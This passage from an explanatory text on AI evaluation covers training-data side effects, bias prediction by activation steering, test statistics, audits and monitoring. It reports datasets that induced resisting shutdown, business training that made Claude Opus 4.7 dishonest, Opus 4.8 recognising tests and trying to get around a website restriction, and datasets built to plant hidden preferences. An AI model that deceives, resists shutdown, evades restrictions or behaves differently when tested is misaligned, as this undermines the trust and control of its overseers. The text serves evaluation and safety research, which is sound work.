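| Any of the eight behaviours that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour that the study had targeted | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance. They could view every example but looked beyond the first ten in only 35% of trials, and they typically spent less than three minutes on each dataset. On the datasets hardest for automated auditors, they beat chance by only 5 points.

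GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did much better, but the 86% overstates its ability. When it missed the targeted behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who always gave that answer would have been right slightly more often than the researchers. The 57% is better evidence that the model could infer something specific from the data.

These figures don't show how predictable ordinary training data are, because the collection is weighted towards effects that are hard to foresee. The datasets are also synthetic and far smaller than those developers use for commercial models. Some of the effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues retrained the same model, but 72% of the datasets also increased the behaviour in all five other models they tried.

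### Business training and honesty in Claude Opus 4.7

A similar side effect appeared in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, reports that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile AI agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and left it out of Opus 4.8.

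Removing it made the model worse at running a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the next setting, the totals were $7,971 and $5,787. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. But Andon Labs found no clear cases of the worrying conduct it had seen in other recent models.

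In hindsight, a connection between business training and dishonesty is easy to imagine, because bluffing can help in a negotiation. But an audit of who appears in the data and how they are described would not have pointed to it. The two versions also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't measure how much of the dishonesty came from the business training. Measuring that would take an ablation in which only this training changed.

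### Predicting side effects before training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, published in February 2026, propose a way to estimate such effects without training the model. They run the existing model on each training example and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of the example. Then they average these states over the n examples:

h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

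Next, they ask the model test questions and add the average to its internal state while it answers:

a′ = a + αh

Here a is the model's normal state, a′ is the altered state, and α sets how strongly the data influence a′. The state is altered at every layer of the model. If the altered model starts giving biased answers, the prediction is that training on the data would have a similar effect.

They tried the method on datasets that appear to have nothing to do with pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City, but were meant to make a model favour one of them. The questions were of the type "What is your favourite animal?" Keyword searches and GPT-4o, which read the data, did not detect any of the four biases. The results for one model, Qwen3-14B, were:

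| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions for the panda and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but greatly underestimated the change. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. Training on an ordinary comparison dataset also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the drop was probably a general effect of fine-tuning and had little to do with the planted bias.

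The way the team chose α makes even the good predictions less convincing. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who hasn't yet trained the model can't know which value will be best. In one test on the Reagan data, raising α from 2 to 3 cut the predicted rate from 21% to about 2%, because such a strong influence makes the model produce nonsense. If "best" means the highest rate, the method also can't predict that training will lower the rate, because the values tried include 0, which always gives the rate before training.

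The method could still be useful for screening. On Qwen3-14B it took 18% to 27% as long as training did, so a developer could check a dataset for many possible side effects before committing to it. But someone has to think of each behaviour and write questions about it. For Opus 4.7, the method could have helped only if somebody already suspected that business training might affect honesty. Wang and colleagues tested datasets in which every example carried the bias, and they expect mixed data to be harder.

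### What a passed test means

Suppose the hospital's classifier detects 90% of malignant lesions in a group of 100 with a ruler and in a group of 100 without one. It then meets the limit of 15 points for missed cancers. The hospital can conclude that a ruler has no large effect on detection for lesions like these, but not that it has no effect, because a gap of about 8 points is still possible.

Passing a test on rulers doesn't show how the classifier handles purple ink or a clinic whose rulers look different. Passing separate tests on rulers and skin type doesn't show how it handles dark-skinned patients whose lesions are photographed with rulers, a combination with perhaps a handful of test images. The results apply only to the version the hospital tested, so the hospital has to run the tests again if the manufacturer updates the classifier.

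If a behaviour that a model should never show doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. A chatbot that produces no slurs in 300 test conversations could still produce them in 1% of conversations. At a million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 conversations with slurs every day.

Another difficulty is that chatbots may behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely transcripts were to be artificial, the model easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble when the session continued a real coding task. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could distinguish real sessions from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. This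 is somewhat reassuring, but building tests from real use is still safer where possible.

### Searching for failures without an audit finding

A tester can look for failing subgroups without naming any attribute in advance. One way is to have a program group the test images within each diagnosis by how similar their internal representations in the classifier are. The tester then calculates each group's error rate and shows the groups with the highest rates to a dermatologist, who tries to work out what the images in each group have in common. Photographs from patients' phones might well be grouped together, because they share blur and odd lighting.

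Some groups will look bad by chance. If the model makes mistakes on 10% of all images and the program forms 20 groups of 20 images, there is a 59% chance that at least one group will have five or more mistakes. As with any unplanned finding, the hospital should confirm a bad group on fresh images.

The evidence for this kind of search is mixed. A radiologist found the chest drains by looking through a model's mistakes, but Belem and colleagues learned little when they tried common clustering methods on their sentences. A program can find groups with high error rates, but a person still has to recognise what connects the cases, and sometimes there is no obvious connection.

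For language models, testers can use open-ended probing, in which another model holds varied conversations with the model under test and looks for problems. Anthropic ran about 2,600 such sessions on Opus 4.8, using two investigator models and about 1,300 scenario descriptions. The investigators could play the user, invent tool results and restart a conversation to try something else. Models then scored Opus 4.8's behaviour on several dozen measures, from flattery to cooperation with fraud.

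Anthropic reports from this audit that Opus 4.8's answers to contested political questions can shift towards the view most associated with the language of the question. Whether it helps with some sensitive requests can also depend on which country the user appears to be in. A tester could follow up with a paired-input test, asking the same questions in several languages, even if no audit of the training data had suggested it.

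Probing can also miss problems. People wrote most of Anthropic's scenarios, so the sessions mainly explore problems that somebody had thought of. Both investigators were Claude models and also scored the results, so they could share a bias with the model they tested. A separate comparison with Petri, an open-source tool, reduced that risk by averaging the scores of judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it used only 346 scenarios. Investigators can also fail to find a problem that exists, as the auditing agent in AuditBench did in most of its attempts when it used only conversation.

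Monitoring a model in use can catch behaviour too rare for tests to find reliably. Anthropic automatically checks most of its staff's use of its models, as well as the transcripts of its own tests. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, Opus 4.8 tried to get around a restriction on which websites it could reach. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 2,600 responses would have a 77% chance of containing no such case.

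Unequal treatment is harder to spot this way because a single response rarely reveals it. A rejected loan application looks the same whether or not the model would have accepted it from someone else. Monitors have to compare results across many people, and for that they again need to know each person's group.

The hospital would also struggle to see its classifier's most serious mistakes. Patients whose lesions the model flags usually get a biopsy, so the hospital soon learns of false alarms. When the model clears a lesion that is malignant, the hospital may not find out for years. To find such cases sooner, dermatologists could re-examine a random sample of the cleared lesions. If the model clears 8,000 lesions a year and 1% of them are malignant, checking one in 20 would uncover about four missed cancers. If three of the four were photographed on patients' phones, someone might notice the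 pattern, but four cases would be far too few to measure the problem. The hospital would then have to start recording who took each photograph and collect enough phone images for a proper test.
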